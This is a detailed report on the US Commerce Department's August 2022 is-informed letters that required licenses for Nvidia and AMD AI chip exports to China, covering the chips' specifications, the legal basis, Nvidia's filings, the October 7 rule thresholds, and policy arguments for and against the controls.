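# The August 2022 US License Requirement on Nvidia and AMD AI Chip Sales to China

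## The chips and the export rules before August 2022

In late August 2022 the US Commerce Department sent Nvidia and AMD individual letters requiring a license to export their most powerful data-center chips to China and Russia. Nvidia disclosed the order on August 31, and it put about $400 million of that quarter's expected sales to China at risk, according to SiliconANGLE's *US restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China and Russia* (2022). With the letters, US policy moved from restricting particular Chinese buyers to restricting a class of AI chip for all of China. On October 7 the department put similar limits into a general rule.

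### What a data-center GPU does

A data-center GPU (graphics processing unit, a name from the chip's origins in computer graphics) is a processor that does many calculations in parallel. Companies put it in servers to train and run AI models. An AI model is, in effect, a very large collection of numbers called parameters. To train it, engineers run examples through it, measure how far the output is from the right answer, adjust every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeat. Most of the arithmetic is the multiplication of matrices, or grids of numbers. A GPU can do this quickly because each matrix multiplication breaks up into many small multiplications that don't depend on one another and can be done at the same time. In the technical post that introduced its H100 chip, Nvidia (2022) describes the chip's "tensor cores" as units specialized for matrix multiplication.

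A chip's peak speed is usually measured in TOPS, trillions of operations per second. A TOPS figure means little without the number of bits per value, because a chip that stores each value in 8 bits instead of 16 gives up some precision but can often work twice as fast. Chipmakers also often quote a doubled figure for "sparse" models, in which engineers have set some parameters to zero so that the chip can skip them.

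Training a large model depends on more than the speed of each chip, because the model does not fit on one chip. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, which take up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) each. The version of Nvidia's A100 with the most memory holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the model takes at least five of them, and training requires additional memory for working data. Engineers therefore split the model across GPUs, so that each holds a piece and passes its results to the next. They also split the training examples among several groups of GPUs. Each group holds a full copy of the model and works on different data, and the groups combine their corrections to the model before the next step.

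Chips working together have to exchange data constantly, and a chip that is waiting for data does no useful arithmetic. Interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, determines how long it waits. Nvidia (2020), in a data sheet for servers with several A100s, lists the chip's dedicated link at 600 gigabytes per second, almost ten times the rate of the standard connection inside a server. Moving 60 gigabytes takes a tenth of a second over the dedicated link and nearly a second over the standard one, and an A100 could do more than 250 trillion operations in the extra time.

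A chip with high TOPS and a slow link can do well on a job that fits on one chip but badly on a job split across a thousand. Buyers can partly make up for slower chips with fast links by using more of them, though this takes more money and electricity. Both the August letters and the October 7 rule used TOPS and link speed together.

### The A100, the H100 and the MI250

Three chips matter here. The A100 came out in 2020 and was Nvidia's main product for AI at the time of the letters. Nvidia announced its successor, the H100, in March 2022 and had not yet begun to ship it that August. AMD, a smaller presence in this market, had launched the MI250 in November 2021. The makers' own peak figures, leaving out the doubling for sparse models, are these:

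| Chip | Speed at 16 bits (TOPS) | Speed at 8 bits (TOPS) | Interconnect (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 624 | 600 |
| Nvidia H100 (estimates of March 2022) | 1,000 | 2,000 | 900 |
| AMD MI250 | 362 | 362 | 600 to 800 |

The A100 figures come from Nvidia's data sheet (2021). The H100 figures were preliminary, but Nvidia's later product page lists 3,958 TOPS at 8 bits, which matches the earlier estimate once the doubling for sparse models is included. All the H100 figures are for the fastest version of the chip.

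AMD's documents give different link counts for the MI250. The main table of the data sheet lists up to six, the notes list up to eight, and the product page lists eight. Each link carries 100 gigabytes per second, so even six would match the A100's total link bandwidth. The MI250 is somewhat faster than the A100 in 16-bit calculations and much slower in 8-bit ones.

### Licenses and named buyers

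The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs US export controls on civilian and dual-use goods under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Many exports need no license. To find out whether one does, an exporter looks up the product on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code and one or more reasons for control, and checks those reasons against a chart of countries. The exporter then separately checks Part 744 of the EAR for restrictions that depend on who the buyer is or what the buyer will do with the goods.

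If the sale needs a license, the exporter applies to BIS and describes the item, the buyer and the intended use. A 1995 executive order also lets the Departments of State, Defense and Energy review the application and recommend an outcome. The government may approve the application, approve it with conditions, refuse it or return it without a decision.

The outcome of a license application depends heavily on the standard of review, which BIS sets in advance for each kind of case. Under case-by-case review, BIS decides each application on its facts. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless the applicant shows good reason to approve, and a "policy of denial" is stricter still. BIS can therefore loosen or tighten a control substantially by changing the standard without changing the license requirement. For example, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*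 (2026) moved a later Nvidia chip, the H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China. Outsiders see little of how BIS applies these standards. The bureau explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that the law requires it to withhold certain licensing information unless it finds that release would serve the national interest.

Before August 2022, US export controls affecting Chinese technology buyers mostly applied to specific, named parties. BIS keeps an Entity List of companies, institutes and other parties that it has reasonable cause to believe are involved, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. A committee from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides who goes on the list. Exporters need a license to sell listed parties items that would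 otherwise not require one. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Recent Actions by Commerce Department Reiterates Increased Enforcement of Export Restrictions* (2022), counted about 600 Chinese entries that September. BIS had added seven of them, all working in space, aerospace and related fields, on August 24, two days before it notified Nvidia.

For goods that did need a license, BIS would generally approve sales to China for civilian use and refuse those that would make a material contribution to weapons systems. This policy already applied to China before a December 2021 rule, according to *Commerce, State Departments Restrict Exports to Cambodia, Citing Corruption, Human Rights Abuses*, a law-firm note on that rule.

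None of these rules covered A100 sales to ordinary Chinese companies. An internet firm or cloud provider that was not on any restricted list and had no known military work could buy the chip without US government review.

### The military end-use rule

The legal basis for the August letters was section 744.21 of the EAR, which began in June 2007 as a license requirement for certain goods intended for a military end use in China. In *Expansion of Export, Reexport, and Transfer (in-Country) Controls for Military End Use* (2020), BIS extended the requirement for China to military end users, so the buyer's identity could trigger it even when the stated purpose was harmless. BIS also added 17 control-list entries to the goods covered, including low-level entries for electronics and information security.

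BIS reprinted the whole section in March 2022 in *Imposition of Sanctions Against Belarus Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022). That text, with a minor amendment in June, was in force when the letters went out. For China, the general rule in paragraph (a) applies when the product is on a special list attached to the section and the exporter has "knowledge" that the product is intended, entirely or in part, for a military end use or a military end user. Knowledge in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter cannot avoid the rule by choosing not to ask.

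The definitions are broad. A military end use includes building the product into a weapon or other military item, and anything that "supports or contributes to" the operation, repair, development or production of such items. Military end users are the armed services, the national guard and national police, government intelligence organizations (a neighboring section covers some military ones), and any person or entity whose actions or functions are intended to support military end uses. This last category can include private companies. BIS reviews license applications for exports covered by paragraph (a) with a presumption of denial.

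The rule was wider for Russia, where it covered almost any product. Since February 2022, BIS had also required licenses to export most items on the control list to Russia, including electronics and computers, and it normally denied the applications. The August letters therefore changed far more for China than for Russia.

Very few exporters applied for licenses under the general rule. In 2020 BIS put the number at two or three applications a year for China, Russia and Venezuela combined, and said companies rarely applied because they were likely to be refused. That is plausible, but the number would also be low if exporters often failed to recognize military customers, since they have to apply only when they know the customer is military.

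### Military-civil fusion

US officials thought this kind of recognition had become harder in China because of military-civil fusion, the Chinese state policy of sharing technology between civilian and military institutions. Thea Kendler, then the BIS official in charge of export administration, described it in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (Kendler, 2022) as a strategy that "seeks to eliminate barriers" between China's military and its civilian research and commercial sectors. BIS had already cited "widespread civil-military integration" in 2020 as a reason for exporters to examine their Chinese customers more closely.

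The policy makes a buyer's civilian status weaker evidence of where a chip, or the work done on it, will end up. It does not by itself make every Chinese company a military end user under section 744.21, because that definition still depends on what the particular company does.

### The individual notice

Paragraph (b) of section 744.21 lets BIS require a license without relying on the exporter's knowledge. BIS may inform a company "individually by specific notice" that it needs a license for particular exports of any product because they carry an "unacceptable risk" of reaching a military end user or serving a military end use in a covered country. Exporters call this notice an is-informed letter. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration can issue it or direct its issue. If BIS gives notice orally, it must provide a signed written version within two working days.

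Apart from speed, this differs from the general rule in that the product need not be on the special list and the exporter's knowledge of the customer no longer matters, because BIS has judged the risk itself. Section 744.21 does not define "unacceptable" risk, set a level of probability, or require BIS to show that any earlier shipment reached the Chinese military.

Regulations from 2001 already let BIS, then called the Bureau of Export Administration, notify exporters individually of an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to nuclear activities, and BIS had a similar power for certain cameras (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). Both of those clauses concern exports to "specified" end users, whereas paragraph (b) of section 744.21 covers specific exports of any item and does not require BIS to specify a buyer, so a notice could cover every customer in a country. Lowenstein Sandler, a law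 firm, told its clients in September 2022 that BIS "rarely uses" these letters.

The presumption of denial in section 744.21 applies to exports with a military end use or end user. A letter can also require a license for a sale to a civilian company, but the section sets no standard of review for that case.

A notice of this kind binds only the company that receives it, because the obligation arises from being informed. BIS publishes nothing and does not change the chip's entry on the control list, and a competitor that knows of no military customer may keep selling an equally fast product. McPherson (2022), in *BIS "Individual" Notice Impose New Export Licensing Requirement on Certain NVIDIA Chips*, explained this to exporters soon after the August letters and advised makers of similar technology to treat the letters as a sign of what BIS was focusing on. At a briefing in October 2022, someone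 told Kendler that computer manufacturers who build the restricted chips into their machines had received no letters. Kendler replied that BIS could not comment on whether it had issued any specific letter.

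## What the letters required and how they became public

BIS does not publish is-informed letters, so the public learned of the August letters from the companies that received them. Neither BIS nor the companies appear to have released the letters since. Almost everything outsiders know about their terms comes from Nvidia's two filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, on August 31 and September 1, 2022, and from a shorter statement by AMD.

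### The notice and Nvidia's first filing

On August 24 Nvidia (2022) published its quarterly results and its outlook for the three months to the end of October. It expected sales of gaming and professional graphics chips to fall while computer makers reduced their inventories, and growth in data-center and automotive products to offset part of the decline. It forecast total revenue of $5.9 billion, according to a news report reposted on Tencent Cloud. Data-center products had brought in $3.8 billion the quarter before, so a restriction on the best of them would affect a large business that Nvidia was counting on for growth.

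The government notified Nvidia two days later, on Friday, August 26, and the requirement took effect at once. Nvidia (2022) disclosed it the following Wednesday in a Form 8-K, the filing in which a US-listed company reports an important event to investors. Mejia (2022), in *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements*, reproduced the main paragraph. By Nvidia's account, it now needed a license to export any of the following:

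- the A100 and the forthcoming H100;
- the A100X, a card that combines an A100 with a network processor;
- Nvidia's DGX servers and any other system containing an A100 or H100;
- any future Nvidia chip that reached thresholds "roughly equivalent to the A100" in both peak performance and the rate of data exchange with other chips, and any system containing such a chip;
- technology to support or develop the covered products.

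The license requirement covered exports to China, including Hong Kong, and to Russia, where Nvidia said it had no customers. The government said the reason was the risk of a "military end use" or "military end user," the terms used in section 744.21.

Nvidia said the requirement would cover a future chip only if it met two thresholds, one for computing performance and one for the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia gave no numbers for either threshold. A chip designer could therefore avoid the requirement by slowing only the links, as Nvidia later did with the A800.

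The clause on technology affected Nvidia's own operations. Nvidia was still developing the H100, partly in China. It warned in the filing that it might not complete the chip on time, might have trouble supporting existing A100 customers, and might have to move some operations out of China. It was already asking the government for exemptions for its internal development and support work.

### AMD and Intel

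An AMD spokesman confirmed the same day that the company had also received new license requirements. Nellis (2022) reported in *AMD says U.S. told it to stop shipping top AI chip* that the requirements stopped shipments of AMD's MI250 to China. AMD believed it could still ship the older MI100 and expected no material effect on its business. A Reuters report that TechCentral carried on September 2 added that the requirement did not affect the MI210 or slower chips.

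Intel, which was preparing a competing chip called Ponte Vecchio, said that "no new export control rules have been published" and that nothing had changed for its business. The first statement was true for Nvidia and AMD too, because an is-informed letter is not a published rule. Intel also had little to lose that autumn because it had not yet released Ponte Vecchio.

### The $400 million

Nvidia's figure of $400 million was the amount of sales at risk in one quarter, not a loss. According to the filing, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* (2022), the company's August 24 outlook had included about $400 million in "potential sales to China" that the new requirement might affect. Nvidia would lose those sales if customers did not want its alternative products, or if the government granted licenses too late or denied them to significant customers. Nvidia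 was trying to keep some of the sales by offering chips that needed no license. Tom's Hardware suggested the A30, a considerably slower Nvidia chip that is less suited to large clusters.

The $400 million is about 7% of Nvidia's $5.9 billion outlook for the quarter and between 10% and 11% of the previous quarter's data-center revenue. China accounted for about a quarter of Nvidia's revenue, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Tumbles After New US Rule Threatens Chip Exports to China* (2022). If that share held for the quarter, Nvidia expected to sell roughly $1.5 billion of products there, and the letter didn't cover most of them. The $400 million excludes any cost of a delay to the H100 and any effects after October.

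### The temporary authorizations

Nvidia made its second filing on September 1, and Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US Govt Approval for H100 Circuit Exports* (2022) reported it before the US stock market opened. The government had granted three authorizations.

Nvidia had permission to make the exports, reexports and in-country transfers it needed to continue developing the H100. (A reexport sends an item from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer passes it to someone else within the same foreign country.) The permission let Nvidia keep using engineers in China and sending sample chips to its manufacturing partners there. Nvidia gave no end date for it. The permission removed what may have been the larger danger, since Matt Ramsay, an analyst at the investment bank Cowen, had written that failure to complete the H100 would probably cost much more than the sales at risk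 that quarter.

Until March 1, 2023, Nvidia could also export what was needed to support US customers of the A100. Tom's Hardware gave the example of sending A100s and parts to China for repair.

Nvidia had permission until September 1, 2023 to fulfill orders and handle logistics for the A100 and H100 through its Hong Kong facility. The letter counted Hong Kong as part of China, so without this permission Nvidia would have needed a license to move these chips through the facility, even for buyers elsewhere.

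The authorizations did not open sales to Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware read them as leaving the license requirement for those sales in place, and Bloomberg noted that Nvidia had not mentioned a license for any Chinese buyer. The companies that run China's largest data centers were among the biggest buyers of such chips. On September 2, Nvidia still had to apply to BIS and wait for an answer before it could sell them A100s.

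### The share price

Nvidia's shares had closed at $150.94 on August 31, Mejia reported. News of the authorizations helped at first, and the shares were down only about 3.6% before the market opened on September 1. They then fell by as much as 12%, to $132.70, the largest drop within a day since March 2020, but recovered partly to close down 7.6%, at a little over $139. AMD closed 3% lower, and the Philadelphia semiconductor index lost 1.9%.

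A one-time loss of 7% of a quarter's sales would not justify a 7.6% fall in a company's value. Investors were probably thinking about Chinese sales in later quarters and possible further US restrictions. Bloomberg's reporting is consistent with this, since it mentioned the authorizations' expiry dates, the lack of licenses for Chinese customers, and a wider fear that chip companies would lose their largest market.

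### Confirmation from BIS and the letters to toolmakers

BIS at first spoke only in general terms. McPherson relayed a statement that the notice resulted from a review of China-related policies, and that BIS might use other legal, regulatory and enforcement tools to keep advanced technology out of the wrong hands. Thea Kendler gave the bureau's first public confirmation of the letters on September 16, three weeks after the notice to Nvidia.

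By then there were reports of more letters. Matei (2022), in *USA sets restrictions on chip and AI factory equipment exports to China*, passed on a report that the Commerce Department had written to Lam Research, KLA and Applied Materials, three American makers of chipmaking equipment, about equipment for making chips below 14 nanometers in Chinese factories. The number labels a generation of manufacturing technology, and a lower number means a more advanced process. Matei's account is second-hand, but it is consistent with the October 7 rule that followed, which covered both AI chips and the machines that make them.

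### The thresholds in the October 7 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) issued the general rule six weeks to the day after it notified Nvidia. For AI chips, the rule added entry 3A090 to the Commerce Control List, along with a companion entry, 4A090, for computers that contain such chips. A chip falls under 3A090 if it passes two tests together:

- its total rate of data transfer to and from other chips, not counting ordinary working memory, is "600 Gbyte/s or more", adding both directions;
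- its speed in TOPS, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, is "4800 or more".

Multiplying speed by bit length puts speeds at different precisions on one scale. A chip that does 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits scores 4,800, and so does one that does 600 trillion at 8 bits. The highest product counts, so a maker can't lower the score by quoting speed at a different precision. The speeds are the highest the manufacturer claims in its documents, without the doubling for sparse models.

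With the makers' figures, the calculation comes out like this:

| Chip | Bits × TOPS | Interconnect (GB per second) | Under 3A090? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 16 × 312 = 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| Nvidia H100 (estimates of March 2022) | 16 × 1,000 = 16,000 | 900 | Yes |
| AMD MI250 | 16 × 362.1 = 5,794 | 600 to 800 | Yes |
| AMD MI100 | 16 × 184.6 = 2,954 | Makes no difference | No |

The A100 exceeds the speed threshold by only 4%. Its dedicated link is exactly at the bandwidth limit, and the standard connection to the rest of the server adds another 64 gigabytes per second, which puts the total slightly above it. BIS very likely chose these two numbers with the A100 in mind. 3A090 would not have covered a version with a 500-gigabyte-per-second link and a slow enough standard connection, however fast it calculated.

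The MI250 meets the rule's criteria with either of AMD's link counts, but it would not if its two halves counted separately, since each would score only about 2,900. AnandTech, the source of the table's MI100 figure, noted that each accelerator in the MI250's family appears as two GPUs. But the rule adds up the speeds of all the processing units in a chip, and AMD had already treated the MI250 as a single covered product in August.

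These results match what the two companies said about the letters, but they do not prove that the letters contained the same numbers. Nvidia wrote of thresholds "roughly equivalent" to the A100 and did not explain how the government measured peak performance. If the letters used the October formula and excluded the MI100 because of its speed, any cut-off above 2,954 and up to 4,992 would have covered the A100 and MI250 but not the MI100. The letters to Nvidia and AMD may also have differed.

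Entry 3A090 covers even a chip that works only at 8 bits, if it reaches 600 TOPS and has fast enough links. An early Reuters report in TechCentral suggested a somewhat different test. It described the affected chips as able to calculate quickly, at huge scale and with high precision, and contrasted them with chips that are fast only at low precision.

### From two companies to every exporter

The main differences between the letters, as the companies described them, and the October rule on chips are these:

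| | August letters | October 7 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Nvidia and AMD, each under its own letter | Anyone exporting the covered chips, including many foreign-made ones |
| Destinations | China (with Hong Kong) and Russia | China |
| Stated reason | Risk of military end use or end users | Regional stability, including military modernization, weapons of mass destruction and surveillance |
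| Thresholds | Roughly the A100's speed and link rate | 4,800 (bits × TOPS) and 600 GB per second |
| License review | Presumption of denial for military buyers; no published standard for civilian ones | Presumption of denial |
| Start | Immediately, on August 26 for Nvidia | October 21 for entry 3A090 |

Leaving Russia out of the new chip control made little practical difference, because the sanctions of February 2022 already covered most such exports. The new reason for control mattered more. Section 744.21 required BIS to tie its notice to a risk of military use, whereas under 3A090 the chip's performance and destination are enough to require a license. A shipment to a Chinese internet company therefore needs a license, and faces the presumption of denial, even if nobody suspects the company of military work. BIS promised case-by-case review for some buyers in China with headquarters in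 the US or certain allied countries, but only for semiconductor manufacturing items.

The rule also covered businesses that the letters had not. Computer makers now needed licenses to export their servers containing A100s to China. So did foreign companies, under a foreign direct product rule, which applies US controls to some goods made abroad with US technology or software. A Chinese company that used certain US software to design a chip of this class needed a license to send the production technology out of China, for example to a foreign factory. BIS expected the new controls on chips and the computers that contain them to bring in about 1,600 more license applications a year, whereas the military end-use rule had brought in two or three.

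BIS separately required a license for certain less advanced products, including some chips below the 3A090 thresholds, when the exporter knew that they would go into a supercomputer in China. It defined a supercomputer as a system capable of at least 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion calculations per second) at 64 bits, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. About 5,100 A100s, each running at its top 64-bit speed of 19.5 trillion calculations per second, would reach the 64-bit threshold. Nvidia therefore also had to check whether a slower substitute would go into such a system before offering it to a Chinese customer.

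The October rule was less strict than the letter to Nvidia in some ways. Shipments already on their way on October 7 could continue without a license if they left before November 7. Owners in China could get repairs and software updates for chips they had received lawfully, except for supercomputer work. BIS also issued a temporary general license, which needs no application, from October 21 to April 7, 2023. It let companies from outside China and certain other countries keep assembling, testing and distributing covered chips in China for customers elsewhere. Nvidia had requested and obtained similar relief for its Hong Kong operations in September.

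Until October 21, companies without a letter could generally still sell such chips to civilian customers in China. Few chips were probably sold this way, because the only two serious suppliers both had letters. BIS used the same method again a year later. It had scheduled tighter chip controls for November 17, 2023, after a 30-day wait, but told Nvidia in October that the requirement applied to its chips immediately, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023).

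## The arguments for and against the restriction

### The national-security case

The Commerce Department did not formally announce the August letters. A spokesperson told the New York Times that the government wanted to stop China from using US technology, under military-civil fusion, to modernize its military, "conduct human rights abuses, and enable other malign activities" (McGregor, 2022, *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales*).

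Kendler gave a longer version of this argument in November 2022 while defending the October 7 rule. Kendler argued that more supercomputing helps the Chinese military process the huge amounts of data that go into planning and carrying out operations, and lets it project more power abroad. The Chinese state can also use advanced computing to silence dissent. Kendler said the rule rested on national security and foreign policy, "not economic considerations."

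Mayer Brown (2022) gave more specific military uses, such as searching satellite images for weapons or bases and filtering digital communications for intelligence. Michael McCaul, the senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote to the commerce secretary that gaps in the earlier controls had reportedly helped China modernize its military, and cited a successful hypersonics test (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2022).

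These uses are a reason to refuse sales to the Chinese military, but US rules already restricted those sales. Supporters of the letters also had to explain why an ordinary Chinese internet company should need a license. Soon after the October rule, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, published *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* by Gregory Allen, who directed its AI governance project. Allen argued that military-civil fusion ties the Chinese military so closely to commercial industry that the US cannot effectively restrict one without the other.

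Allen's main example was an earlier restriction that covered only military buyers. In 2015 the US government blocked Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputer centers, including the National University of Defense Technology. Intel's direct sales stopped, but shell companies kept buying the processors, and the university used them to build new world-leading supercomputers. Allen concluded that the Biden administration had given up trying to separate military from civilian customers.

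The example is good evidence that a ban on named buyers can fail. But shell companies can also get around a countrywide ban by buying chips in another country. The new controls did not cover Chinese-owned companies in countries such as India, and Allen warned that Chinese cloud companies could buy more chips than their foreign data centers needed and smuggle the rest into China.

### Evidence from Chinese military purchases

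In June 2022, two months before the letters, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Silicon Twist*, a study of how the Chinese military buys AI chips. *Silicon Twist* drew on about 66,000 purchase records that military units and state-owned defense companies had published in 2020. According to Zafar's *AMD, NVIDIA & Intel’s Advanced Chips Easily Available To Chinese Army*, researchers kept about 21,000 records for equipment and searched them for words such as "processor" and "GPU." This left 323 contracts, of which 24 explicitly mentioned chips suited to AI.

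The 24 contracts covered 97 identifiable chips. US companies had designed nearly all of them, and the researchers found no contracts for Chinese-designed AI chips. The orders went to seven Chinese intermediaries, none on the Entity List or the separate US list of military end users. CSET thought that probably none of the 97 chips would have needed an export license. Most were GPUs, which were not controlled, and the military end-user rule did not cover chips made outside the US and shipped from there, even if a US company had designed them.

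According to Zafar, one of the seven sellers, Sitonholy, seems to have been an official Nvidia distributor that also supplied Chinese universities. Screening customers is difficult when a distributor like this has plenty of legitimate business, and Nvidia might never learn that a few of its chips had gone to an army unit.

Ninety-seven chips would fill only about a dozen servers with eight chips each. The real total could be much higher, since the military also awarded close to 2,000 classified contracts between March and December 2020 that the researchers could not see. The records also do not prove that the suppliers delivered the chips. The study therefore provides strong evidence of how chips could reach the military, but weak evidence of how many did or how much they helped.

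CSET's recommendation also differed somewhat from what the government did. CSET favored controls based on a chip's technical characteristics, as in the letters, but wanted allies to take part, particularly Taiwan and South Korea, where most of these chips are made. It warned that an embargo on AI chips would alienate those partners and endanger the US chip industry. The letters fell somewhere between CSET's proposal and an embargo, because they covered every customer in China but only the fastest chips, and the US acted alone.

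More recent records add a second reason to restrict civilian buyers. CSET researchers McFaul and Bresnick wrote in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026) that Chinese military units were asking suppliers for systems built on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and other commercial developers. One unit wanted a DeepSeek model to help control a group of unmanned vehicles. Developers had trained many of these models on US-designed chips, so a chip sold to a civilian company could help the military without leaving the company's data center.

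Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the Chinese military doesn't need US chips and "simply can't rely" on them for security reasons. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of military requests for advanced US-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, including one in May 2025 for sixteen H100s, so the military still wanted the chips. But many of the requests also required Chinese technology, and the researchers could not tell how widely the military used American chips. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* also found a broad network of would-be suppliers, including Sitonholy, but the records do not show whether controlled goods arrived.

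### Objections from industry and Beijing

Nvidia's objections in 2022 were the commercial warnings in its filings, and after the September authorizations its main remaining objection was the loss of Chinese sales. The industry also worried that, in the longer term, losing these sales would leave less money to develop the next generation of American chips. CSET's June study put China's share of global AI chip consumption at about 25%. It estimated that a full embargo would cost US chip designers billions of dollars a year, with "potentially catastrophic consequences" for the industry and for innovation. The letters covered much less than that. Allen suggested that the $52.7 billion in the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes the US semiconductor industry, might partly make up for lost revenue. But much of that money pays for factories in the US, and Nvidia and AMD rely on manufacturers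 in Asia, so it is a poor match for their losses.

The restriction had a military purpose but would also hurt Chinese civilian users. Brady Wang, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, expected Chinese companies to fall back on older chips and make slower technological progress. CnEVPost's *China voices opposition to US export restrictions on Nvidia GPU chips* (2022) noted that electric-car makers used the restricted chips in research and development.

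On September 1, 2022, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Wang Wenbin accused the US of "sci-tech hegemony." He said it was stretching the idea of national security to hold back developing countries and keep a monopoly on advanced technology (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on September 1, 2022*). Shu Jueting of the Commerce Ministry said the same day that the restriction violated fair competition and international trade rules and would hurt American companies as well as Chinese ones.

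In the published accounts, neither spokesperson named the trade rule in question or addressed the claim that the chips helped the Chinese military. Wang's charge about motive is harder to dismiss. BIS said it was acting for national security, but Allen, who supported the October policy, described it in a CSIS publication as "actively strangling large segments of the Chinese technology industry." If military and civilian technology are inseparable, a policy against military technology will look much like one against civilian technology.

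### Would denial help Chinese chipmakers?

Some critics expected the restriction to strengthen the Chinese companies that compete with Nvidia. The consultant Zhong Xinlong predicted in the state-run China Daily that it would "fuel the development" of Chinese AI chips, although weaker software would slow the change (Ma 2022, *Nvidia gets US nod to export key chip H100*).

Allen argued that Chinese chip designers could not win customers because Nvidia's products were better, and that without customers they could not earn the money or build up the software to improve. By one estimate, Nvidia had 95% of AI chip sales in China. Many of its customers there also used CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, and would have to rewrite a lot of code to switch. Allen's conclusion was that a ban on Nvidia's best chips gives these customers a reason to do that work and sends their money to Chinese suppliers.

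Allen accepted this logic and wrote that the September policy would not make sense by itself. In Allen's view, the rest of the October rule addressed the problem by making it harder for Chinese companies to design advanced chips, have foreign factories produce them, or buy the machines to produce them at home. A Chinese designer that gained Nvidia's customers might therefore be unable to supply them.

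Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, was less sure in *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet* (2022). He explained that chip designers, factories and toolmakers improve by working closely together. Chinese firms had little reason to do so while the best designers could use Taiwanese factories and Chinese factories could buy foreign machines, but the controls would force them to. Sheehan expected severe damage to China's chip supply for one to three years, but thought the effect after a decade was very uncertain. Foreign firms might also remove American parts from their products to escape US rules. After the US restricted satellite exports, the US share of the world satellite export market fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% a decade later.

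By 2025 US policymakers were having the same argument about a slower Nvidia chip, the H20. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argued that a scarcity of American chips would increase investment in Chinese ones, particularly at Huawei. Because Huawei sells phones and other devices across much of the world, foreign customers might prefer to buy everything from Huawei if its AI chips came close to American ones. The article therefore favored selling China "highly capable (though not the most capable) chips."

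The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington research institute, disagreed a few weeks later in *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025). The article compared a chip to a generator, which the maker can't control after the sale and the owner can later replace. It argued that Beijing would fund a domestic chip industry with or without U.S. sales, so the sales would only give China more computing power in the meantime. As evidence that customers can leave Nvidia, it cited Anthropic, which had moved most of its computing to other chips, and Google DeepMind, which trains its Gemini models on Google's own chips.

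The American examples show that companies can overcome the CUDA barrier. They are less useful for predicting what Chinese developers would do, because those developers had weaker alternatives than the excellent ones available to Anthropic and Google. The examples also give some support to Brookings, since a ban gives customers a good reason to leave Nvidia if they are able to.

The two sides seem to disagree mainly about what was holding Chinese chipmakers back. Ryan Fedasiuk, lead author of the CSET study, told FedScoop in 2022 that China was already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on semiconductors, and doubted that new controls could accelerate a push that was "dialed up to 11." That is a good reply if money was the constraint, but it doesn't address Allen's and Sheehan's point about customers and working partners, which subsidies can't easily replace.

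### The dispute over private letters

Other critics accepted the aim but objected to the use of private letters, which nobody outside the government can comment on in advance. Nancy Fischer, a trade lawyer, said in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) that some recipients thought the letters were unfair because BIS did not always send them to competitors.

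McCaul was willing to be tough on China, and his letter criticized BIS for denying fewer than 1% of license applications for Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC during six months in 2020 and 2021, although both were on the Entity List. But he also asked why some firms had apparently received letters from BIS while others with similar products had not, and why some had carve-outs and grace periods. He wanted to know how BIS chose recipients, whether they had to hand over lists of their Chinese customers, and whether BIS had any deadline for reviewing their applications. McCaul was a senior member of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which oversees export controls, but he apparently could not find this out from public sources.

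The restriction also caused confusion. According to Allen, reporters assumed that it covered only Nvidia's and AMD's current chips, and investors spent a month reacting to one part of a larger policy. Nvidia's first filing mentioned future chips, so careful readers could have avoided the first mistake, but they could not have known what else was coming. China Daily's headline presented permission to continue developing the H100 as permission to export it. Yicai Global's *US' New Rules Are Not a Complete Ban on AI Chip Sales* included a clarification from Nvidia.

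The argument for the letters is that they work immediately. *Biden to hit China with broader curbs on U.S. chip and tool*, a Reuters report in Lincoln Daily News, explained that they let the Commerce Department skip a lengthy rule-writing process. A public proposal would have given Chinese customers time to stock up, and Allen reported that Chinese companies were already buying far more chipmaking equipment than they needed because they expected new controls. The unequal treatment also ended fairly soon, when the general rule came 42 days after the notice to Nvidia. That rule gave exporters a public text, but BIS took comments until December 12, after the chip controls had taken effect, so companies had no formal say beforehand under either method.

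### The notices of April 2025

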